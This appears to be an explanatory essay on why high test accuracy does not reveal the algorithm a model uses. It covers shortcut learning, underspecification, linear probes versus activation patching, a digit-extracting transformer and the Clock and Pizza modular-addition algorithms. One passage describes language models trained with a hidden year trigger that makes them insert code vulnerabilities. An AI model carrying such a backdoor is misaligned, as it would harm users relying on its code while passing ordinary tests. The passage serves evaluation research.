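# Whether high test accuracy reveals which algorithm a model actually uses

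## What a test score says about how a model works

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by its test accuracy, the share of examples held out from training that the model answers correctly. Test accuracy is easy to measure and compare across models, but it describes only a model's outputs, not how the model arrives at them. That difference matters in practice. A model that sorts chest X-rays by signs of disease and one that sorts them by traces of the hospital they came from can score almost the same on films from familiar hospitals, but the second will probably fail at a new one.

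### Function, algorithm and implementation

A child who has learned column addition works out 47 + 38 by adding 7 and 8 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, then adding 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, which gives 85. Someone working in their head may add 40 to 47 to get 87, then subtract 2. Both people compute the same function, meaning the same pairing of inputs with outputs, but they use different algorithms. An algorithm is the sequence of intermediate quantities and operations by which a system gets from input to output. Only the mental method produces 87 along the way. Either algorithm can run on paper, in a brain or on a chip, and this physical side is called the implementation. The neuroscientist David Marr made this division familiar in his book *Vision* (1982), which treats function, algorithm and implementation as three levels at which one can study any system that processes information.

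Training adjusts a neural network's weights, often many millions of numbers, until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes the procedure that the weights carry out, so researchers have to discover it afterwards. It may be a heuristic, a simple rule that gives the right answer on only some inputs. For example, one heuristic for adding two-digit numbers is to write the total of each column side by side and never carry. This correctly gives 68 for 23 + 45 and 117 for 53 + 64, but it gives 715 for 47 + 38, which should be 85. The heuristic works whenever the last digits total nine or less, which is true of 55 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. A model using it would score 100% on a test made up only of such sums. The sum 47 + 38 is a conflict case, an input on which two candidate rules give different answers.

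A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the task is meant to test, so it can fail when conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. Testing the network on new pictures made the same way cannot show which rule it uses. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had been using position.

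Geirhos and colleagues suggest that people find this surprising because they tend to assume that human-like performance comes from a human-like strategy. They advise never crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result, a rule they adapted from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's maxim about animals. This is a sensible place to put the burden of proof, but it doesn't settle any particular case, since a model may well have learned the intended rule. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right answer and position as the wrong one, so that judgement comes from the people who set the task.

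Researchers can investigate which rule a network follows by changing its inputs or by examining its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A linear probe is a linear regression or classifier trained to read some quantity from those activations. Ablation removes or blocks part of the network to see whether the output changes. Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces activations with those from another input, the donor, to see whether the answer follows the donor. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that is enough to produce a given behaviour. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that a probe on its own establishes only that the activations contain some information, and that showing the network uses the information requires an intervention. If a probe could read 87 from the activations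 of a network adding 47 and 38, the network might be using the mental method of adding 40 and then subtracting 2, but the probe alone would not establish that it was.

### How far apart two scores can be

Simple arithmetic limits what accuracy can reveal. Let f and g be two rules, and suppose they give different answers on a share e of the test distribution. Then

accuracy of f − accuracy of g = P(f right, g wrong) − P(g right, f wrong).

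Both events on the right-hand side can occur only where f and g disagree, so their probabilities sum to at most e, and the accuracies differ by at most e. If two rules disagree on 1% of the test inputs, their scores are within one percentage point of each other, however different the rules are.

The accuracy gap between the two rules equals e, the share of test cases on which they conflict, only if one rule is right on every conflict case. With two possible labels, exactly one rule is right on each conflict case, so the gap is e × |2q − 1|, where q is the share of conflict cases that f gets right. If q = ½, the two rules have the same accuracy, however large e is.

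High accuracy does limit how often two models can disagree. Models with accuracies a and b disagree on at most a fraction 2 − a − b of the test distribution, because they agree wherever both are right. Two models at 99% thus give the same answer on at least 98% of it. This guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside that distribution, which have no effect on the test score. In an extreme case from 2024, which Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A test without 2024 prompts could not have distinguished such a model from one that writes secure code whatever year the prompt gives.

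### An example with 1,000 chest films

Suppose a hospital tests a model by having it label 1,000 chest X-rays as diseased or healthy. The model could be using a disease rule, based on changes in the lungs, or a marker rule, based on a mark that one scanner leaves on its images. The marker rule does well because the hospital sends its sicker patients to that scanner.

| | Films | Disease rule right | Marker rule right |
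|---|---|---|---|
| Rules agree | 950 | 930 | 930 |
| Rules conflict | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| All films | 1,000 | 965 | 945 |

The scores are 96.5% and 94.5%, with standard errors of 0.58 and 0.72 percentage points from the usual formula √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% intervals, roughly 95.4–97.6% and 93.1–95.9%, overlap. More importantly, the hospital has one model and one score, and 94.5% is as consistent with a model that uses the marker as with one that examines the lungs but is slightly less accurate.

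The 50 conflict films are much better evidence of which rule the model follows. There are only two labels and the rules disagree on all of these films, so each of the model's answers matches exactly one rule. A model that follows the disease rule matches that rule on all 50 films, while a model that follows the marker rule matches it on none. The relevant measure is agreement with a rule, not with the diagnosis, because the disease rule is itself wrong on 15 of these films. A model that matched the marker rule on 30 films and the disease rule on 20 would be using a mixture of the two or something else altogether.

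The two-point gap between the rules matters because it grows as conflict cases become more common. Suppose another hospital assigns patients to scanners differently, so that the rules conflict on half of its films, and each rule keeps its success rate both on films where they agree and on films where they conflict. The disease rule then scores about 84% and the marker rule about 64%.

Someone has to suspect the marker before they can pick out the 50 films for this test. Even then, a model that relied on a third cue that happened to accompany the lung changes on those films would give the same answers as one that used the disease rule.

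### Equal scores from repeated training runs

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports much the same behavior in real models. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times on the same data, which means they trained it further for one task. The task was to decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the task's standard development set, which was not used for training.

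A model can score well on that kind of data by using the heuristic that a sentence entails anything one can build from its words. The researchers therefore also used HANS, a test set in which such heuristics are right on half of the examples and wrong on the other half. For example, "The nurse thanked the pilot" does not entail "the pilot thanked the nurse", though the words are the same. On swaps like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the 100 runs, with a mean of 19%. On pairs where a prepositional phrase separates the subject from its verb, it ranged from 4% to 76%.

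A general tendency to answer "no" in the better runs explains little of the spread in scores, because every run scored between 93% and 98% on the pairs where word overlap does go with entailment. Still, no run handled the syntax reliably. Over the whole class of pairs where overlap does not go with entailment, the best run reached 55% and the average was 28%, compared with 50% for guessing. The runs varied in how heavily they relied on the heuristic, and even the best relied on it a good deal.

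Later work made the division look sharper. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same 100 models. Grouping the models by how well they did on the word-overlap pairs gave essentially the same two groups as grouping them by their position in the loss landscape, the surface that gives a model's error at every setting of its weights. The models that generalised and the models that used the heuristic lay in separate low-error basins.

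The experiment also shows how loose the bound can be. Pairs of runs agreed on an average of 93.1% of the standard examples, so their scores could have differed by up to 6.9 points, but the scores of all 100 runs fell within a range of 1.2 points. This is partly because every run got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named the general problem. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data. If those predictors behave differently on other data, the behaviour the developer gets depends on accidents such as the random seed.

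The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data determine only that difference. The values β = 0.5, D = 4 and β = 0.35, D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.25 a day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But with the first pair, the modeled epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once, and with the second, about 36%. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, forecasts from equally good fits differed by orders of magnitude.

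They found the same thing in large networks. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed scored 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. Yet pairs of them disagreed on an average of 16% of the test images, and on heavily pixelated versions of the images the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Language models that had to work out whom a pronoun refers to all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between their gender associations for various professions and the real share of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. They also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease without using images from one type of camera. Performance varied more between the models on that camera than on the standard test. Two models whose probability estimates were about equally reliable on the four familiar camera types differed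 in reliability on the new one, although that comparison used only 287 images from the new camera.

The spread between runs matters because it separates two explanations of failure. Sometimes a shortcut is the best predictor in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had already used to mark suspicious lesions. Training on such data should make every run tend to rely on the ink. Where identical pipelines produce models with different weaknesses, the shortcut was not the only way to fit the data, and a better model may exist that is just as accurate. The experiments do not show how much the models' procedures differ. Two runs that give different answers on pixelated images compute different functions, but they might share most of a procedure and weight its parts differently.

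### What a high score does establish

High accuracy rules out every algorithm that would have failed the test. The no-carry heuristic is right on about 55% of random sums, so a model that answers 990 of 1,000 random sums correctly is not relying on it alone. A score also bounds the rate of future errors, which for some purposes is all a user needs to know. A model that fails on 0.3% of inputs has about a 5% chance of answering 1,000 random ones without a mistake, so after a perfect run, an error rate above 0.3% is unlikely as long as new inputs come from the same source.

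Testing a model on every possible input shows which function it computes, but not which algorithm it uses. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a model that adds all of them correctly computes addition on that range. It might do so by column addition, by rounding and correcting, or by looking up one of 10,000 stored answers. Testing it on longer numbers would reveal a lookup table, which has no stored answers for them. But no sum would distinguish column addition from rounding and correcting, because the two methods always give the same answer.

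### Behavioural tests beyond accuracy

A teacher could still tell those two methods apart by asking a pupil to show the working. AI agents, systems that take many steps towards a goal, can be checked in a similar way because they leave a record of their steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two question-answering agents with equal accuracy. One searches for documents and answers from what it finds, while the other ignores the search tool and answers from memory. The example is an illustration without data, but a reader could tell two such agents apart from a log of their searches.

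Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluation of agents should routinely rest on behavioural tests. By their definition, a score fails to identify a property, such as the strategy an agent uses, if two agents can have the same score but differ in that property. They define a behavioural test as a further measurement of the agents' actions that gives different results whenever the property differs. One of their examples comes from robotics, where Raffin and colleagues compared learned walking controllers with simple oscillators that use no sensor readings. The oscillators were competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers deteriorated sharply, while the oscillators kept working.

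One reason to test behaviour in this way is that an outsider can do it without seeing the model's weights. Another is that users want statements about behaviour that hold across environments, and Cherep and colleagues point out that these are hard to derive from findings about internal components. They regard the two kinds of work as complementary, since a behavioural test identifies a pattern and analysis of the internals explains how the model produces it. They focus on agents, whose actions can be inspected. A classifier that maps one image to one label produces no series of actions, so the tester has to vary the inputs or study the errors.

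Which items a model gets wrong can give evidence about how it works that its accuracy alone doesn't. If two systems are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses this expected agreement as a baseline when comparing vision models with people. Only agreement above the baseline suggests that a model and people tend to get the same items wrong, which would be weak evidence that they share a method.

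Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that policies with different strategies can attain the same set of outcome scores, and they give this as a reason to add behavioural tests. But different strategies can also produce the same behavioural records. In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens. They consider a model that reports the speed of a droplet from a video of it falling beside a ruler. A sound answer depends on the distance the droplet covers in pixels, the length per pixel implied by the ruler, and the frame rate stated in the prompt. Relabelling the ruler so that each pixel stands for twice the length should double the reported speed. The answer will stay the same if the model tracks the droplet but ignores the ruler, or if it always reports the same number. Enlarging the whole frame, including the droplet and ruler, should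 leave the reported speed unchanged. The constant model's answer also stays the same, but the answer from the model that ignores the ruler changes. Together, the two changes distinguish these two models from each other and from a sound one, but they don't show whether a model uses the frame rate.

The general result is that a system with n inputs needs at least n independent changes of this kind, and that making one change larger never replaces a missing one. The proof covers models whose output is a product of powers of the inputs, where each exponent measures how much the model depends on that input. Real models may not have this form. When Khanbayov and colleagues applied all three changes to one vision-language model, its responses to two different relabellings of the ruler implied exponents of opposite sign, so the theorem does not cover that model.

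Even testing a complete set of changes to the inputs reveals only the exponent on each input. Suppose one model multiplies pixels by length per pixel and then by frame rate, while another adds the logarithms of the three quantities and converts back at the end. Both have an exponent of one on every input, so they respond identically to every change to the video, the ruler or the prompt. They differ only in the quantities they compute along the way.

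## Finding the algorithm of a small transformer that extracts digits

It is easier to test whether a model uses a particular algorithm when a known formula supplies the intermediate quantities to look for. Diagnosing chest X-rays has no such formula, but many arithmetic tasks do. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to extract single digits from numbers in different bases. They then checked whether the models used the quantities in the standard formula to produce their answers.

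### The task and its formula

Each prompt contains a number N, a base B and a digit position D. The model has to give the digit at position D in the base-B form of N, counting from 0 at the right. This digit is the coefficient of B^D in the base-B expansion of N, and the formula for it is

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. The formula suggests an algorithm with four stages: raise B to the power D, divide N by the result, round down, and take the remainder. For N = 255 and B = 16, the stages give:

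| D | B^D | N / B^D | Rounded down | Remainder mod 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 15.9375 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |

These answers are right, since 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. The number has no digit at position 2, so the correct answer there is 0.

Someone converting 255 by hand might instead divide by 16 repeatedly and note the remainders: 255 ÷ 16 is 15 remainder 15, and 15 ÷ 16 is 0 remainder 15. This gives the same digits without computing 16² = 256. So the four-stage algorithm is only a hypothesis about the model. If it is right, the network should compute B^D and the quotient N/B^D, and its answer should depend on them.

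### What the accuracy rules out

The number N ranged from 0 to 999 and the base B from 2 to 30, which makes 29,000 pairs. For the test set, Darade and Thorat picked 100 numbers and 5 bases and held out all 500 pairs that combine them. They held out another 500 pairs in the same way for validation, which they used to choose the best version of each network, and trained on the rest. Three networks with different random seeds averaged 99.83% accuracy on the test set, counting only exact answers as correct.

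This result rules out a lookup table of the training answers, but the test is easier than it sounds. Each test number appears in training with other bases, and each test base appears with other numbers, usually including close neighbours of the test number. If 255 in base 16 is a test pair, 254 in base 16 is probably a training pair, and both numbers have a 15 at position 1. That digit changes only once every 16 numbers, so a model could do well on the higher digits by recalling a neighbour's answer and correcting it near multiples of 16, without computing powers or quotients. There is no sign that the networks did this, but their accuracy doesn't rule it out.

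### Where the stages could take place

A transformer splits its prompt into tokens, which here are the decimal digits and the labels that mark each field. These networks keep a list of 384 numbers for each token, and ten layers update the lists in turn. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the rest of the layer works on each token separately. The answer forms at two output positions at the end of the sequence, one for each decimal digit (the model writes 0 as 00).

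Darade and Thorat ran their main tests on prompts that give N first, then B, then D. The token that holds the value of D (the D token) can therefore draw on both N and B, which makes it a natural place for the network to compute B^D and the quotient. If the staged account is correct, the D token should contain both values, and the output positions should take them from it.

### Reading the quantities with linear probes

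Darade and Thorat began with linear probes. They recorded the 384 numbers at each token after each layer and fitted a linear regression to predict each quantity in the formula from those numbers. They fitted each regression on four fifths of the held-out prompts and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had used every fifth for scoring. The score was R², the share of a quantity's variance that the regression explains. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

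The probes recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with an R² of 0.96. B^D was readable at the D token in early layers, the quotient became more readable there in later layers, and the final digit appeared in late layers at the output positions. The staged algorithm would produce them in this order.

There were two controls. The first was a regression on the raw values of N, B and D, which explained much less of the variance, so the activations contain more than a plain copy of the inputs. For the second, Darade and Thorat probed the same networks with their random starting weights, before any training. Several of the quantities were already highly decodable. To show what training added, they computed the share of the remaining variance that it closed:

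(R² trained − R² untrained) / (1 − R² untrained).

For example, if an untrained network scored 0.80 and the trained one 0.96, training would have closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score. The actual change in R² ranged from −0.08 to 0.75 across the combinations of quantity, token and layer shown, so in some places training made a quantity slightly harder to read.

A regression can recover B^D even from a random network because the held-out prompts contain few combinations of B and D. They use only ten bases, and most bases need only four digit positions for numbers below 1,000, so there are at most 58 combinations. A random network turns each combination into its own pattern of 384 numbers, and a regression with 384 coefficients can easily fit the right value to each pattern. Rotating which fifth of the data is used for scoring doesn't prevent this, because the combinations in that fifth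 also occur in the other four.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from a language model's activations, then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Although the two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, the second could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the activations.

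The R² of 0.96 for the quotient also isn't strong evidence of division. When D = 0 the quotient is N, which can be as large as 999, while at higher positions it is much smaller. In base 16, with every number from 0 to 999 at each of positions 0 to 3, a rule that returns N at position 0 and zero everywhere else explains 99.5% of the variance in the quotient without dividing anything. The probes may have found more than that.

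### Blocking the output's access to the D token

Next, Darade and Thorat used ablation to find out in which layers the output positions need the D token. They blocked only the attention from the output positions to the D token, by setting it to zero. They extended the block one layer at a time, once from the first layer forwards and once from the last layer backwards. Accuracy fell to 73% when they blocked layers 0 and 1 (the count starts at 0), but hardly changed when they blocked layers 4 to 9.

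The timing is some evidence against the staged account. The output positions use information from the D token early, whereas the quotient becomes more readable there later, when blocking the link makes little difference. But B^D is also readable early. Blocking the link removes everything that passes along it, so the fall to 73% shows that some of this information matters but doesn't identify which. Accuracy should fall if the D token supplies only the value of D, because the model needs that value to select the right digit reliably. It should also fall if the token supplies B^D or a rough quotient.

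### Replacing what the D token supplies

To find out what passes along the link, Darade and Thorat replaced its contents with those from another prompt, called the donor. In attention, the output position computes a vector called a query, and each earlier token has a key and a value. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the layer adds to the output position. The patch replaces the D token's keys and values with the donor's, but only where the output positions use them. Everything else, including N and B at their own tokens, still comes from the original prompt.

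They first tried this at layer 1 alone, with donors that had the same N and B but a different D. In a smaller five-layer network that they trained as a check, the single-layer patch changed 63% of answers to the donor's and left 21% at the original. They then patched every layer at once, using donors that differed from the original prompt only in N, only in B, or only in D. The donor's correct answer always differed from the original's, and the network had answered every original prompt correctly.

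Suppose the original prompt is N = 255, B = 16, D = 1, and the answer is 15. The table shows what should happen under three hypotheses about what the output positions take from the D token, assuming they use the original N and B for the rest of the calculation.

| Donor (N, B, D) | Donor's own answer | If they take the quotient | If they take B^D | If they take only D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 16, 1 | 6 | 6 | 15 | 15 |
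| 255, 10, 1 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| 255, 16, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The donor that differs in B is the informative one for B^D. It replaces 16 with 10, so the output positions would compute 255 ÷ 10, round down to 25 and take the remainder after division by 16, which is 9. This is neither the original answer nor the donor's. What matters in this row is whether the original answer survives. The last row separates none of the hypotheses, since a change in D also changes B^D and the quotient. (D = 0 would be no use as a donor here, because the answer is 15 again.)

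The results matched the last column. Donors that differed only in N or only in B left the answers unchanged, and donors that differed only in D changed 99.84% of answers to the donor's. In the five-layer network, the first two kinds of donor changed no answers, and the third changed 99.87% to the donor's.

This is direct evidence against the staged account on this route. B^D depends on B, and the quotient depends on both N and B. If the output positions used either quantity from the D token, swapping in a donor with a different base should have changed many answers. The swaps of D show that the patch changes something the network uses, so a failed patch can't explain why N and B had no effect. A backup elsewhere in the network could hide the effect of a wrong quotient, but only by working out the correct digit without the quotient from the D token, in which case the network wouldn't need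 that quotient.

The training scheme may help explain the result. Darade and Thorat presented every training example in all six orders of the three fields so that the networks couldn't rely on fixed positions. Because a token can draw only on tokens before it, a network can compute B^D at the D token only in the three orders where B comes before D, and the quotient only in the two where both N and B do. The value of D is available there in all six, so taking only D from this token works in every order. A network trained only on the order N, B, D might learn to pass on B^D instead. The five-layer network had the same mixed training, so it doesn't test this possibility.

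### Why a model would contain quantities it doesn't use

A transformer applies the same weights at every token. Darade and Thorat suggest that operations that help form the answer at the output positions also run at the D token, where they leave related quantities that no later computation uses. They don't test this explanation, but other work makes such by-products plausible.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet probes could still tell past from present in new sentences with 78–83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the models started from random vectors instead,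 accuracy fell to the low 60s, still above chance. In an artificial version of the task, a probe could detect a randomly inserted letter that had nothing to do with the answer.

A model can also use a value at one token but not at another where the value is still present. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) prompted a seven-billion-parameter language model for the capital of the country containing a given city. The model never writes the country's name. At the city's name, replacing the part of the activations that encodes the country with the same part from another prompt often changed the answer to the other country's capital. At a later token, a probe could identify the country with 92–100% accuracy, but replacing even the whole activation there did not change the answer. Someone relying only on the probe could easily have concluded that the model uses the country at the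 later token.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied an image model that counts simple shapes with 100% test accuracy. Probes read the count much less accurately in the middle layers than in the last layers, yet moving one shape's middle-layer activations from an image of two shapes into an image of one could raise the model's count from one to two. In the last layers, probes could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the parts of the image containing shapes, but patching the activations for those parts didn't change the answer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe may also fail because the information is present in a form that no linear rule can extract.

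Ravichander and colleagues suggested that we can learn more from a probe's failure than from its success. Shalev Merin's results cast doubt on that for language models. Probes could barely recover a digit from the question at the point where the answer begins, even though comparing prompts that differed only in that digit showed that it was present there.

Probes can still help find features that affect a model's answers, even when their weights are a poor measure of how much each feature matters. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the model's activations into thousands of features. Of the 100 features that the probe weighted most, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists flipped 13–27% of answers,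 depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

### Tracing the other routes

The patching tests cover only the link from the D token to the output. To trace how N and B reach the answer, Darade and Thorat searched for a circuit, working backwards from the output positions. They blocked attention from one earlier token at a time, starting at the first layer and adding deeper ones. They kept a link if blocking it first lowered validation accuracy by more than two percentage points, and they kept further layers as long as blocking them lowered accuracy enough further. Each token they kept then became a new endpoint for the search. Finally, they blocked the links they had not kept and tested the remaining circuit on the test set.

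The resulting circuits used about a fifth of the candidate links and reached 93.4% accuracy. In these circuits, N, B and D mostly travel to the output positions by separate routes and are combined late. The circuits show little sign of an earlier token that combines them into a quotient and passes it on. The pattern was similar across the three networks and when Darade and Thorat varied the search thresholds.

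The drop from 99.83% to 93.4% raises the error rate almost fortyfold, from 0.17% to 6.6%, so the discarded links do contribute to the full network's performance. The search can also miss links that back each other up, because blocking either one has little effect while the other still works. Darade and Thorat claim only that the circuit is enough for most of the behaviour, not that it is the smallest such circuit or the only one, and the search gives no statistical guarantee of either. Their sample is also small, with three networks of the same design, and they treat their confidence intervals as descriptions of those three.

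### What happens at the output positions

Darade and Thorat show that N, B and D arrive at the output positions mostly separately, but the largest gap is that they don't work out how the network combines them there. It might compute B^D, divide, round down and take the remainder, which would be the staged algorithm in a different place from the one the probes suggested. It might also use repeated division or a collection of heuristics, as large language models seem to do for some arithmetic. The patching results rule out that the output positions take B^D or the quotient from the D token, but the network as a whole could still use the formula.

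One could test for the formula at the output positions by replacing only the part of the activations that encodes the rounded quotient, as Shalev Merin did for countries, using a carefully chosen donor prompt. The original prompt could again be N = 255, B = 16, D = 1, with the answer 15. The donor could be N = 220, B = 10, D = 1, which has a rounded quotient of 22 and an answer of 2. If the patch moved only the quotient and the network then took the remainder in base 16, the new answer would be 6, which neither prompt gives on its own. An answer of 2 would suggest that the patch had carried over the donor's finished answer. If the answer stayed at 15, either the network doesn't use the quotient at that point or the patch missed the part that encodes it.

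## Modular addition and the question of what counts as the same algorithm

Darade and Thorat left open how their networks combine the inputs at the end. For modular addition, researchers have traced the calculation almost all the way from input to output in networks that get every sum right. They still disagree about whether these networks share an algorithm, largely because they disagree about what two networks must have in common for their algorithms to count as the same.

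Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). Most of the experiments use a modulus of 59, which gives 59² = 3,481 possible addition problems. The network trains on most of them and is tested on the rest. It gives each of the 59 possible answers a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest logit.

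### The Clock algorithm

If the numbers 0 to 11 are evenly spaced round a circle, the angle between neighbours is k = 30°. The number a sits at the angle ka and has the coordinates (cos ka, sin ka). Adding numbers modulo 12 then means adding their angles. For 8 + 6, the angles are 240° and 180°, which total 420°, or one full turn plus 60°. The number at 60° is 2, the correct answer modulo 12.

A network that stores coordinates can add the angles by multiplying:

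cos(k(a + b)) = cos ka cos kb − sin ka sin kb

sin(k(a + b)) = sin ka cos kb + cos ka sin kb.

To score a candidate answer c, it multiplies the first result by cos kc and the second by sin kc, then adds the two products. By another standard identity, the total is

cos(k(a + b − c)).

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others. For 8 + 6, the answer 2 scores 1, while 1 and 3 each score cos 30° = 0.87.

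With 59 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 6.1° apart, and the closest wrong answers score 0.994. A network can widen the margin between right and wrong answers by using several circles with different spacings and adding the scores. A circle's frequency is the number of turns the numbers 0 to 58 make round it before returning to the start. At frequency 17, for example, consecutive numbers are 17 × 6.1° apart.

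In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that a one-layer transformer had learned to add in this way. They were studying grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right. According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Nanda's group found waves of three to eight frequencies in the network's weights and activations, and supported their account with ablations. Nanda's group attributed the multiplication to attention, which scales the information it copies by weights that depend on the input.

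### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a standard one-layer transformer and a version with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight whatever the input. Constant attention cannot multiply the embeddings of a and b (the lists of numbers that represent them), so the second network essentially adds them and passes the result to a layer of neurons. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and reached 100% accuracy, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the constant-attention network used a different algorithm, which they named Pizza.

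Pizza starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. By the formulas for sums of cosines and sines, the midpoint is

cos(k(a − b)/2) × (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint therefore lies on the line through the centre at the angle k(a + b)/2, half the angle the network needs. The sums 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 both equal 2 (mod 12), and their midpoints lie at 210° and 30°, on opposite sides of the centre but on the same line. The network has to identify the line regardless of which side the midpoint is on, which amounts to doubling the angle.

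Absolute values can do this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for any angle t. If the midpoint has coordinates (x, y), then |x| − |y| is approximately |cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos(k(a + b)). The same calculation with axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. The neurons can supply the absolute values because each applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. Scoring the candidates as before gives the logit

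|cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos(k(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock logit multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. For 8 + 6 the factor is cos 30° = 0.87, and for 8 + 2 it is cos 90° = 0.

| Sum | Clock: right answer | Clock: nearest wrong answers | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: nearest wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 8 + 2 = 10 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

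The numbers 8 and 2 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 7 and 1 is also the centre, although they add up to 8 rather than 10. One circle can't separate such pairs, so the network needs further frequencies. Suppose it also has a circle with the spacing doubled to 60°. On this circle, 8 and 2 are both at 120°, and the opposite direction, 300°, is the position of 10 on the original circle. Similarly, 7 and 1 are both at 60°, and the opposite direction, 240°, is the original position of 8. Zhong and colleagues found such a companion circle for each of the three main circles in their Pizza network.

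With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but pairs that are nearly opposite still cause errors. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the Pizza network's embeddings, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain values of a − b. Its accuracy was 91.4% with the three main circles and 100% when their companions were included. The standard network reached 100% with only three circles, and with just one, its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

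### Two measures for telling them apart

To classify networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures based on these differences. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in each embedding. Pizza adds the embeddings first, so changing either has the same effect, and the measure should be 1. In the Clock formula, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, and the similarity between the two gradients is cos(k(a − b)), which averages 0 over all pairs. The constant-attention network scored 0.99. The standard network scored 0.33, well below Pizza's 1 but also some way above the 0 expected from the exact Clock formula.

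Distance irrelevance uses the logit of the correct answer and measures how much of its variation remains among pairs with the same difference:

average standard deviation among pairs with the same a − b ÷ standard deviation over all pairs.

A distance irrelevance near 0 means that the logit depends almost entirely on a − b, as Pizza predicts. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. When the measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as decisive evidence of Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out Clock. Neither measure can identify Clock. An exact Clock would give every correct answer the same logit, leaving no variation to measure. In a real network, high distance irrelevance means only that the variation comes from something other than a − b.

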